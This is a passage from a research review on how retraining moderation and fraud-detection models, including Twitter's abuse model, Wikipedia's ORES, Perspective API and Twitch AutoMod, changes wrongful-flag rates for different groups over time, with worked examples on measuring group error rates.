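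Twitter's own staff audited the model. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company trained it partly on a random sample of tweets, weighted by how often people had viewed each one. Because abuse is rare, the company also included tweets that the current model scored highly or that users were likely to report. Five annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its label.

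| Sample | Abusive | Not abusive | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, weighted by views | 8,175 | 378,415 | 2% |
| High scores or likely reports | 39,018 | 89,050 | 30% |
| Total | 47,193 | 467,465 | 9% |

The sample of tweets that the previous model had scored as likely abusive or that users were likely to report made up a quarter of the training data but supplied 83% of the abusive examples (39,018 of 47,193). A new model therefore learned about abuse mostly from these tweets.

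This way of sampling can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Suppose 10,000 tweets contain a certain word and 500 of them, or 5%, are abusive. The current model gives high scores to 1,000 of these tweets, including 400 of the abusive ones. If annotators label those 1,000 and a random 100, the training data will contain 1,100 tweets with the word, of which about 405, or 37%, are abusive. A tweet with the word is then about seven times as likely to be abusive in the training data as on the platform.

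The same sampling also brings in corrections, since annotators labelled 70% of the high-scoring and likely-reported tweets as not abusive. The old model had presumably misclassified many of these tweets, and the new one could learn from the corrected labels. Whether retraining reduces or entrenches a bias would depend on the balance between these two effects and on the annotators, who may misjudge dialect and reclaimed slurs.

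To find out which tweets the model wrongly flagged, Yee and colleagues fitted a second, simple model that predicted these mistakes from a tweet's words. They then examined the 350 words most strongly associated with a wrongful flag, out of 6,313. The list included:

- words for identities, such as "gay", "Muslim", "Jewish", "trans", "lesbian" and "Black"
- reclaimed insults, such as "bitch" and "slut"
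- words people use to object to prejudice, such as "racist" and "privileged"
- places and current events, such as "Palestine", "Ethiopia" and "abortion"
- swear words that often serve a grammatical purpose, such as "ass" and "fuckin"

"White", "male", "Republican" and "conservative" were on the list too, so the errors did not fall only on marginalized groups. The words also show what a tweet was about, not who wrote it.

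Yee and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by adding about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets that contained some of these words. Most of the added tweets were harmless. The team measured the result with AUC, the probability that the model scores a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one. For each word, they calculated it in three ways:

- If both tweets contain the word, the AUC measures how well the model recognises abuse among tweets with that word.
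- If only the harmless tweet contains the word, a low AUC means that the word tends to cause wrongful flags.
- If only the abusive tweet contains it, a low AUC means that the model tends to miss abuse with that word.

The difference between the best and worst words on the measure for wrongful flags shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, but the typical spread between words barely changed, and some words' scores got worse. The team tested many features of the data and found none that explained which words improved. The added tweets were several months newer than the rest of the training data, which could account for some of the improvement. Adding random examples should have helped more consistently if skewed sampling were the main cause of the errors.

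Annotators labelled more than one in six of the added tweets abusive, compared with 2% of the view-weighted sample. The words therefore help predict what annotators judged abusive, and some difference in wrongful flags would be hard to avoid.

The audit shows a disparity between words at one point in time. It can't show a trend, because the search for over-penalised words used an earlier version of the model than the measurements did. In its one comparison of two models, an update intended to reduce wrongful flags apparently made them more likely for some words, and its developers couldn't tell why. Twitter retrained the model regularly, but Yee and colleagues don't link any update to abusers changing their tactics.

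### Instagram's account bans

The best-known evidence about account bans comes from internal Facebook research leaked to NBC News, which reported on it in July 2020 after speaking to eight current and former employees. According to Gizmodo's summary of the NBC report, *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram's Racist Algorithm*, staff at Facebook, which owns Instagram, studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts in mid-2019. They found that Black users were about 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts under these rules. The employees told NBC that managers had instructed the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share their findings with colleagues. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* also summarises NBC's account.

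Facebook replied that the researchers' method was flawed. Alex Schultz, a vice president, cited ethical and methodological concerns about such research, and the company didn't deny having halted it. The objection to the method is partly fair, because the researchers inferred race from users' activity on the app, which is an uncertain guide to race, as dialect is. The 50% figure also compares how often the rules would disable accounts, rightly or wrongly, so it doesn't measure a difference in errors.

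A difference in ban rates between two groups could reflect a difference in wrongful bans or in justified ones. Suppose the rules disable 200 of every 100,000 accounts in one group and 300 in the other. If 150 of the bans in each group are justified, wrongful bans are three times as common in the second group (150 against 50). If the second group instead has 100 more justified bans than the first, wrongful bans are equally common in both. Facebook was in the best position to find out which case was closer to the truth, and halting the research left the question open.

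Gizmodo and The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram's Algorithm Banned Black Users* both report that Instagram modified the rules with the 50% disparity before launching them, and that its researchers weren't allowed to test the modified version for racial bias. The disparity under the rules Instagram used is therefore unknown. Some coverage, such as The Hill's report that Facebook introduced the system despite the finding, makes it sound as if the original rules took effect.

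NBC also obtained an internal chart from July 2019 that compared the hate speech Facebook's automated tools removed with what users reported. Relative to user reports, the tools removed disproportionately more hate speech against white people and too little against Black, Jewish and transgender users. Gizmodo attributes this to a policy that treated attacks on every race and gender alike, so the tools removed remarks about white people that few users found offensive. People differ in how readily they report abuse, so user reports are an imperfect standard, but the chart suggests that some groups were less protected than others.

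Of these cases, Instagram's comes closest to documenting a shift at the time of an update, because staff compared groups before the new rules took effect. But the published accounts don't give the disparity under the old rules, so the new rules may only have preserved an existing disparity. The accounts also don't indicate that Instagram was responding to people who had learned to evade the old rules.

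Instagram later said in *Equity updates* (Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth, 2021) that it was auditing its automated enforcement and had introduced "model cards", which require teams to consider a new model's effects on particular communities before launch. The statement contains no error rates. In November of that year, MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021) reported that Instagram's parent company was still looking into whether its platforms treated users differently by race. The Press Herald reports that the civil rights auditors Facebook hired in 2018 say they never learned the details of internal research on harm to minorities.

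### Wikipedia's flags

Wikipedia gives outsiders much more data to study, because its edit history is public. Volunteers look through recent edits and undo, or "revert", those that damage an article. On many language editions they can use RCFilters, a tool that puts coloured flags on suspicious edits. The flags depend on scores from ORES, a machine-learning system that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Volunteers can also see whether an editor has registered an account and created a user page, and they tend to be more suspicious of people who haven't.

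*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) used regression discontinuity to measure how the flags changed volunteers' decisions on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Edits that score just above and just below a threshold should be almost equally likely to be damaging, but only those above it get a flag. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is therefore probably due to the flag. The researchers included only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold and allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase.

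The table gives their estimates of the share of edits reverted on either side of a threshold.

| Flag | Editors | Just below threshold | Just above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
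| | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

ORES was biased against unregistered editors and overestimated how often their edits were damaging, perhaps partly because its training data counted many edits by established editors as harmless without anyone checking them. Yet its flags narrowed the gap in reverts between unregistered and registered editors, from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower threshold and from 18.0 to 5.7 at the higher one. Hill explains why in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, a summary of the study on the blog copyrighteous (2026). Volunteers were already watching unregistered editors closely, so the flags mainly drew their attention to damage by registered editors that they would otherwise have missed.

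This result is evidence that a biased model doesn't always lead to equally biased decisions. When people make the final decision, a model's effect depends on how they would have decided without it. An update that made ORES slightly more biased could still leave volunteers' decisions less biased than they would be without flags. This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that blocks accounts automatically.

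However, the benefit to unregistered editors was limited. The gap narrowed because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered editors, and they also reverted more by unregistered editors. Among registered editors, flags at the lower threshold instead widened the gap between those without a user page and those with one, from 1.6 points to 10.7. ORES was also biased against editors without user pages, but less than against unregistered editors, so the size of the model's bias doesn't predict which gap will grow. Hill mentions a replication by Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu, which suggests that differences between Wikipedia communities also matter.

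Some reverts are correct, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimated mistakes by counting "controversial" reverts, those that a third editor later undid. Among reverted edits by unregistered editors, the controversial share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold. The researchers take this as evidence that flags lower the false positive rate. But the flags also raised the share of these editors' edits that were reverted, from 33.5% to 50.2%. An unregistered editor's chance of a controversial revert therefore apparently rose, from about 1.0% per edit (33.5% × 3.08%) to about 1.4% (50.2% × 2.81%).

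The study also measures only what happens near a threshold. It doesn't show how many good edits ORES scores above one. Unregistered editors made about 87% of the edits near the "likely damaging" threshold. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES, but couldn't isolate its effect because reverts varied so much over time. They also think it's unlikely that many vandals craft their edits to get a low score. Their study provides good causal evidence about flags, but not about retraining or adapting to adversaries.

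### Fake reviews and email

Fraudsters on review sites adapt, and the honest users most at risk of being wrongly flagged may be those with the fewest reviews. In *Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study detectors that judge a review partly by the same person's other reviews. If a detector simply averaged the suspicion scores of a person's reviews, someone with one fake review scoring 0.9 and nine genuine ones scoring 0.1 would average 0.18, so experienced reviewers could hide an occasional fake. A newcomer whose only review was honest but scored 0.9 would keep that score, because they would have no other reviews to lower it.

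Liu and colleagues say that new reviewers face a higher risk of false detection, but their main measure is how well a detector ranks fake reviews above genuine ones within each group. Detectors did better on it for people with few reviews, possibly because newcomers' fakes are easier to catch. The measure doesn't test the claim about false detection, because it doesn't show how many honest newcomers a detector would flag at a given threshold. The detectors were also research models trained on Yelp data, not Yelp's own software, which *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (2023) examines.

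If fraudsters keep opening new accounts, an operator might update its detector to treat short histories as more suspicious, which would wrongly flag more honest newcomers. Testing this would require comparing false positive rates for new and experienced reviewers before and after such an update. Liu and colleagues compare detectors on fixed datasets, so they measure a disparity but not whether an update changed it.

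Martins da Cruz and Cormack's email experiments tested the effect of retraining but did not compare groups of people. Davidson and colleagues compared how often a classifier labelled two groups' tweets as spam, but the classifier was a research model tested at only one time. Neither study followed several groups of senders through updates to a working filter.

### Coded spelling

Some users disguise harmless words to avoid wrongful flags. On TikTok, creators write "seggs" for "sex" or "le$bean" for "lesbian", a practice known as algospeak. Spammers and abusers also disguise words, and a model that uses only the text may not be able to distinguish them from honest creators. An operator that retrains its model to recognise disguised words could therefore penalise both groups.

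Creators say that a coded spelling often works for a while and then stops, so they have to invent another. If they are right, honest users are caught in the same cycle of evasion and updating as adversaries, and people who discuss sexuality, race or mental health are affected most. But a creator sees only that a video disappeared or attracted few viewers. The cause could be a new version of the model, a changed threshold, a complaint from another user or ordinary variation in popularity.

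In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary creators about their experiences of moderation on TikTok and how they think the platform works. Participants felt the algorithm confined Black creators to a narrow range of roles. Such beliefs, accurate or not, can change what people post and therefore the data available for the next model. They are not evidence of how often the platform makes mistakes.

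### Twitch's chat filter

Twitch, a live-streaming service, lets streamers filter their viewers' chat messages with a machine-learning tool called AutoMod. Twitch says in Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven* that over 80% of channels use it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested AutoMod from outside the company in December 2024 and January 2025 for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). They created streams that only the research team could see, sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through the chat, and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked at its strictest setting.

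| Dataset | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless comments in DynaHate at the same rate, so its decisions were no help in telling them apart. The reported block rate for harmless posts in SBIC may be slightly too high, because Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive.

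AutoMod relied heavily on particular words. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod blocked all 110. They also asked a language model to write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest one, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear. The sentences were built around phrases likely to trigger the filter, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often AutoMod wrongly blocks everyday chat. But they suggest that people who discuss their own identity or teach others about prejudice face a higher risk of wrongful blocks.

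The audit also tested disguised words. Small changes, such as added punctuation or altered spelling, cut the share of sensitive phrases that AutoMod caught from 100% to as little as 4%. A few common terms were exceptions, including the n-word, which AutoMod recognised in every disguise except when the letters were reversed. Twitch may have strengthened the filter for the words that abusers disguise most often. If so, this would be a clear example of adapting to adversaries in a way that disadvantages one group, the people who use a reclaimed form of the same word. But Shukla and colleagues tested AutoMod during a single period, so their results can't show when or why it gained this ability.

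### The links that outsiders cannot see

No outsider has observed the whole sequence in any of these cases: a change in adversaries' tactics, an update, a rise in wrongful flags against one group, and the effect of those mistakes on the next version.

The operator's reason for an update is the hardest part of this process to observe. Twitter's audit describes regular retraining, and the reports about Instagram describe a new rule, but neither ties the change to a particular form of evasion. Without that information, an outsider who found a rise in wrongful flags couldn't tell how much of it came from adapting to adversaries and how much from a new policy, new annotators or a change in what people post.

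Outsiders also can't usually run an old and a new version on the same cases. The Twitch researchers could see AutoMod's decisions and the stated reasons for them, but not which version had made each one. Some messages disappeared before AutoMod reached them, apparently because of a separate list of banned words that Twitch doesn't document. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' bots, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to keep even this limited access.

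Wrongful flags are hard to observe by group because outsiders rarely know which flags were mistakes, and platforms often don't know which group a user belongs to. Twitter's staff used words as a substitute for groups, and Instagram's staff inferred race from activity. Wikipedia is easier to study because registration status is visible, but registration status doesn't define a social group the way race or age does.

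The effect of mistakes on later training data is also mostly hidden. Twitter published the composition of one training set, but not of the sets before and after it. Twitch has been testing Smart Detection, a feature that learns from moderators' actions in a channel and so could learn their biases, but Shukla and colleagues did not audit it. There is more evidence that mistakes drive people away. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which newcomers to Wikipedia were less likely to keep editing after other editors reverted their work. Those studies don't show whether losing these newcomers made later models worse for people like them.

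Wikipedia offers the best chance of filling some of these gaps. TeBlunthuis and colleagues obtained trained versions of ORES, its code, its past thresholds and the exact times when changes took effect. Another team could run successive versions on the same edits and compare their errors for registered and unregistered editors. This comparison could meet the first two requirements but probably not the third, because Wikipedia vandals seem to make little effort to evade the model.

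## What do studies that follow models over time find?

Researchers could send a text to Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, save the score, and send the same text again years later. This makes its versions easier to compare than those of most platforms' models, and makes it the best-documented case of a moderation model that its operator kept retraining. Other studies follow records or models over several years, mostly in settings where nobody is trying to fool the model.

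### Perspective's first six versions

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

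Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity model gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training comments, especially the short ones, words like "gay" appeared disproportionately in abuse, so the model had learned to treat the words as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw added harmless comments containing these words and retrained the model.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, compared the first version with the sixth. They used 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates and 50 identity words. Half of the sentences were toxic. The table converts two of their measures into percentages for six of the words. "Other" sentences contain a different identity word.

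| Word | Harmless sentence outscores other toxic ones: version 1 | Version 6 | Harmless sentence outscores other harmless ones: version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 57% | 9% | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 43% | 16% | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 33% | 2% | 97% | 91% |
| transgender | 7% | 1% | 91% | 82% |
| queer | 1% | 2% | 78% | 88% |
| black | 1% | under 1% | 76% | 82% |

The comparison with toxic sentences comes closer to measuring wrongful flags. The first version usually rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about someone else. By the sixth version this was uncommon, though harmless sentences containing "gay" were still a problem.

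Among harmless sentences, however, those containing "queer" or "black" ranked as more toxic in the later version than in the earlier one. They still scored below nearly all toxic sentences, so a sensible threshold would seldom flag them. Because the ranking is relative, their scores may have fallen, but by less than those of other harmless sentences. Even so, the update helped some groups and left others relatively worse off.

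Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments from online forums, which people had labeled for toxicity and for the identities mentioned. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version did better for most identities, but not for Black or Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless training examples. The two versions differed little on the full set of comments.

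Retraining can therefore narrow a disparity, at least when the developer aims it at that disparity and adds the right data. The groups here are the people a comment mentions, as in the audit of commercial moderation services, so the result is little evidence of how retraining affects people who write in a dialect. Jigsaw also made this change to correct its own model's bias, not to respond to adversaries.

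### The drop in May 2022

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) used Perspective to estimate how much of the discussion of news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube was toxic each week in 2022. In May, the service began returning much lower scores for many comments.

Wu and Resnick could tell that the model had changed, and not the conversation, because they had a fixed set of labelled comments. In November 2021, crowdworkers had judged 3,460 comments posted that August, with five workers judging each one. Wu and Resnick used these labels to work out, for each version of Perspective, what share of comments with a given score people found toxic. After the update, any given score corresponded to a higher share. Toxicity seemed to fall sharply on all three platforms in May when they averaged the raw scores, but it hardly moved when they converted scores into shares separately for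 each version.

An operator that hid every comment scoring above 0.7, for example, would have hidden fewer comments after the update, even with the same threshold. Its false positive rate would probably have fallen and its false negative rate risen. The effect on any one group would depend on how many of its comments had scores close to the threshold. Wu and Resnick compared platforms, not dialects or identities, and found that a comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter. Using one threshold for all three would therefore have affected their users differently, both before and after the update.

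They don't give a reason for the drop. In the same year, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) described a new Jigsaw model that reads text byte by byte, without relying on a fixed vocabulary. Jigsaw's researchers tested it on disguised words, among other things. The timing alone can't establish that this model caused the drop, but if it did, evasion was one of the concerns behind the update.

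### The same prompts, scored twice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test of the same kind in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into a prompt and its continuation. Researchers give the prompts to language models to see whether the models continue them with abuse. The collection's creators scored all of it with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023.

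| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5, counted as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of a prompt | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

The prompts whose toxicity scores changed most suggest who gained. One about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about the mother of a man named Ajay Singh fell from 0.84 to 0.01. Others concerned Bitcoin, arthropods and internet-connected devices. The older version evidently reacted to unfamiliar names and terms, so people who write about Indonesia or India probably face fewer wrongful flags from the newer one. Words such as "black" and "white" were also common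 in prompts no longer rated toxic.

The biggest rises mostly involved swear words in unusual forms, such as compounds, respellings and letters replaced by asterisks, as one would expect if the model had become better at reading disguised words. Some of the newly flagged text looks harmless, such as a remark about someone's own "a*s" in shorts, which rose from 0.23 to 0.67. Another prompt, which rose from 0.21 to 0.91, combines a respelled swear word with "be talking", a construction typical of African American English (AAE). One sentence can't show a trend, and the swearing may account for the whole rise, but the example illustrates how better detection of disguised spellings could affect a dialect's speakers.

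The study compares two versions on identical text, so changes in what people write can't explain the difference between them. But the prompts have no human labels, so the fall of nearly half in flags could reflect both fewer wrongful flags and more missed abuse. The study also doesn't compare groups of writers.

Scores from different dates can also distort comparisons between systems. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, had been live for about six months and covered 37 models when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' existing output. Toxicity scores changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same output. A platform that compared this year's toxicity scores for two groups of users with last year's could make the same mistake.

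### Updates without a record

Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language keep changing. They criticize Jigsaw for keeping no public record of the changes and giving users no way to stay with a particular version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but said it couldn't announce them all.

Without such a record, researchers can't turn separate studies into a history. Several teams found that Perspective was too quick to flag African American English (AAE), reclaimed slurs or LGBTQ content. If tests from 2019 and 2024 found different gaps between groups, the cause could be a better model, a different threshold or different posts. Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were or what instructions they followed, so outsiders could measure a disparity but not trace it to a source.

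An old version's mistakes can also persist after it is replaced. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 concerned filtering the training data of language models with Perspective, and 61 used it to evaluate them. If a filter wrongly removed posts in AAE from a training set in 2021, a better version of Perspective in 2023 did not restore them. Likewise, anyone who uses the scores published with RealToxicityPrompts still gets a toxic rating for the Indonesian football club.

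This history will soon be harder to fill in, because Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these as a fixed baseline and compare them with any scores that earlier papers published for the same texts. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions. Unless it does, nobody will be able to test how the gap in errors between two groups changed by running the 2017 and 2026 versions on a new set of harmless posts from both.

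### Abuse detectors that fall behind

Never retraining a model would avoid all these problems, but the model would get worse at its job. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured how much worse on five datasets in four languages. They trained each classifier twice, once with posts split randomly between training and testing, and once with the earliest 70% for training and the latest 15% for testing. The table gives F1 scores for classifiers built on pretrained language models.

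| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Tested on later posts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Waseem and Hovy) | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English (Founta) | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

Longer periods mostly brought larger drops. The Chinese dataset is the exception, perhaps because it covers only sexism and its topics changed less. A general-purpose language model that had not trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset did better on its later tweets than on a random selection, with an F1 of 71.5 against 64.3, so the later tweets were not simply harder.

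The averages don't show which kind of error grew. Just under a third of the tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset are abusive. Given that share, the published accuracy and recall imply that the model missed about 26% of abusive tweets on the random split and 66% on later tweets (the false negative rate), while the share of harmless tweets it wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) fell from about 9% to about 3%.

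If other detectors age in the same way, failing to update them mainly harms the targets of abuse, and the danger to harmless users comes when the operator retrains them. Jin and colleagues never update a model after its first training, so they don't test the effects of retraining. They cite a 2020 study of Italian hate speech about immigrants in which training data closer in time to the test posts helped greatly, while more data did not. Neither result is broken down by dialect or any other group. Jin and colleagues' datasets may include posts by abusers who changed their wording to escape detection, but the experiment can't separate those changes from ordinary changes in topic and language.

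### Twelve years of college records

*When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does compare groups, although its subject is education. It used records for 1,307,789 students who entered 23 American community colleges between 2010 and 2021 to predict which first-year students would return the following autumn. For each college, it always tested predictions on the 2021 entrants but varied the training data from the most recent year alone to all the years since 2010.

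As the researchers added older records, predictions slowly improved at some colleges, stayed about the same at others, and improved and then got worse at others. The researchers then compared accuracy, measured by AUC as in the Twitter audit, across four groups defined by gender and by whether students belonged to an underrepresented minority. They took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC.

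Unequal concept shift predicted this difference. Concept shift is unequal when the link between students' features and their chance of returning changes more for some groups than for others. A difference of 0.1 between groups on the study's measure of concept shift was associated with an AUC gap about 0.056 larger (p = .002). Unequal covariate shift, in which the mix of students changes more for some groups than for others, had no detectable relationship with the gap.

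A simulation by Yao and colleagues suggests why older training data can make a model less accurate for one group. The link between features and outcome changed over 50 periods for one of two groups and stayed the same for the other. As older data entered the training set, the model became less accurate for the changing group and slightly more accurate for the stable one. The old records still described the stable group correctly, so training on them fitted the model more closely to that group's pattern.

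Something similar could happen when fraudsters change tactics within one group, because old training data would then mislead the model more about that group. But discarding old data isn't a safe fix, because it widened the gap between age groups in Pombal and colleagues' bank simulation. In the college records, no single group was consistently worse off. The college study also varies how much past data is used to predict a single year, so it doesn't follow a deployed model through successive updates.

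### A new unemployment model every year

Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, study something closer to an ordinary retraining schedule. They used German labour-market records from 2010 to 2016 to predict whether newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later. Employment agencies can use such predictions to decide who needs help. For each year, the researchers trained a new random forest with the same settings and features and tested it on the following year's data.

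Schenk and Kern measured overall performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of long-term and shorter-term cases that the model got right. It stayed steady from year to year, so anyone watching it alone would have concluded that the routine was safe. Over the same years, the gap between non-German and German job seekers' false negative rates grew considerably. The models also increasingly exaggerated how much the two groups differed in long-term unemployment. Schenk and Kern chart these trends but don't give the figures.

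This is good evidence that regular retraining doesn't keep a group gap stable. However, the study involves no adversaries, and its errors are failures to identify people likely to need help, not wrongful accusations. The chart also shows only the difference between the groups, so non-Germans' own error rate may not have risen. Since the model and the test year changed together, the cause could be the new models, a change in who was looking for work, or both. Running every model on every year's data, as Holzinger and Colletti propose, would separate these explanations.

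### When the population changes and the model does not

When only the share of harmful cases in a group changes, a fixed model's error rates stay the same, but the share of the group that it flags and the share of those flags that are correct can both move. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves this on the assumption that harmful cases in the group look the same as before and that harmless ones do too. Write p for the share of harmful cases, TPR for the share of them that the model catches, and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

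share of the group flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

share of flags that are correct = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

Suppose fraud in one group rises from 1% to 3% of applications, while the model still catches 60% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants.

| Measure | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
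| Share of the group flagged | 5.55% | 6.65% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10.8% | 27.1% |

If fraud in a second group stays at 1%, the system no longer flags the two groups equally often, although an honest applicant in either group is as likely to be flagged as before. The paper proves that no better-than-chance classifier can keep flag rates equal through such a change, unless the changes in the groups happen to offset each other in an exact proportion. It proves a similar result for the share of flags that are correct.

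Adversaries violate the paper's assumption by changing what harmful cases look like. This raises a fixed model's false negative rate, but can't by itself raise the false positive rate, which depends only on the model, the threshold and the harmless cases. So if a group's measured false positive rate rises while the model and threshold stay the same, either the group's honest members or the labels have changed. Fraudsters' new tactics affect honest people's error rates mainly through the operator's response.

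Retraining is one such response, and it removes the guarantee that error rates stay the same. Suppose an operator flags anyone with at least a 40% estimated chance of fraud. Based on their features, an honest applicant has an estimated 20% chance when 1% of applications from their group are fraudulent. If that share rises to 3%, the odds of fraud roughly triple for everyone in the group. A retrained model that has learned this gives the same applicant a 43% chance and flags them, even though they have done nothing differently.

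### Four features that no study combines

To observe a cumulative shift and connect it to adversaries, a study would need real adversaries who react to the model, repeated retraining, error rates by group, and measurements at several points in time. None of the studies in the table below has all four. Schenk and Kern's study lacks only the adversaries. The Perspective studies cover a service that abusers had reason to evade, but the ones that follow its later updates don't measure errors by group. The table also includes two studies from earlier sections, the four-round fraud experiment and the audit of Twitter's model.

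| Study | Real adversaries | Repeated retraining | Errors by group | Several points in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkan and colleagues (Perspective) | No | Yes, versions 1 and 6 | Partly, by identity mentioned | Two versions, one set of tests |
| Wu and Resnick (Perspective) | Possible, not identified | Yes, one update | No, only by platform | Yes, weekly in 2022 |
| Pozzobon and colleagues (Perspective) | Possible, not identified | Yes, 2020 and 2023 | No | Two |
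| Jin and colleagues (abuse detection) | Possible, not identified | No | No | Earlier and later posts |
| Yao and colleagues (colleges) | No | No, but varying amounts of history | Yes, by AUC | Twelve years of records, one test year |
| Schenk and Kern (unemployment) | No | Yes, yearly | Yes, false negatives | Yes |
| Pombal and colleagues (bank fraud) | Real fraud, but no reaction to the models | Simulated, four rounds | Yes, false positives | Yes |
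| Yee and colleagues (Twitter) | Possible, not identified | One comparison of two models | Partly, by word | No |

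## How can a group's error rate be measured without full labels or known identities?

To calculate a group's false positive rate, an operator needs to know which cases were harmless and which of those came from members of the group. Operators of fraud systems rarely find out whether the cases they block were actually fraudulent, and most platforms never ask users about their race or dialect. Even an operator with both kinds of information can mistake chance variation for unequal treatment if it compares many groups.

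### Finding out which flags were wrong

Operators have four main sources of labels, and each supports different estimates.

| Source of labels | False positive rate | False negative rate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all cases | Yes | Only with a very large sample | Reviewers' time |
| Review of flagged cases only | Roughly, if harm is rare | No | Missed harm stays hidden |
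| Appeals | No | No | Many people never appeal |
| Random release of blocked cases | Yes | Yes | Some released cases do harm |

Moderators can usually judge a post whether or not the system flagged it, so a platform can have them label a random sample of all posts without seeing the system's decisions. Suppose one group writes 10% of posts and 2% of its posts are abusive. A sample of 10,000 would then contain about 980 harmless posts from the group but only about 20 abusive ones. An estimated false positive rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, while an estimated false negative rate of 40% would have a margin of about 21 points, which is too wide to be much use.

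A random sample can give a misleading error rate if it favours some tweets over others. The sample that Yee and colleagues describe at Twitter favoured widely viewed tweets, which suits a company that wants to know how much abuse its users see. It suits a study of wrongful flags less well, because the model's penalty meant that flagged tweets reached fewer readers. If a harmless tweet gets 100 views when unflagged and 60 when flagged, a false positive rate of 5% appears as 3.1% in a view-weighted sample. An auditor could correct for this by giving each sampled tweet a weight of one divided by its views.

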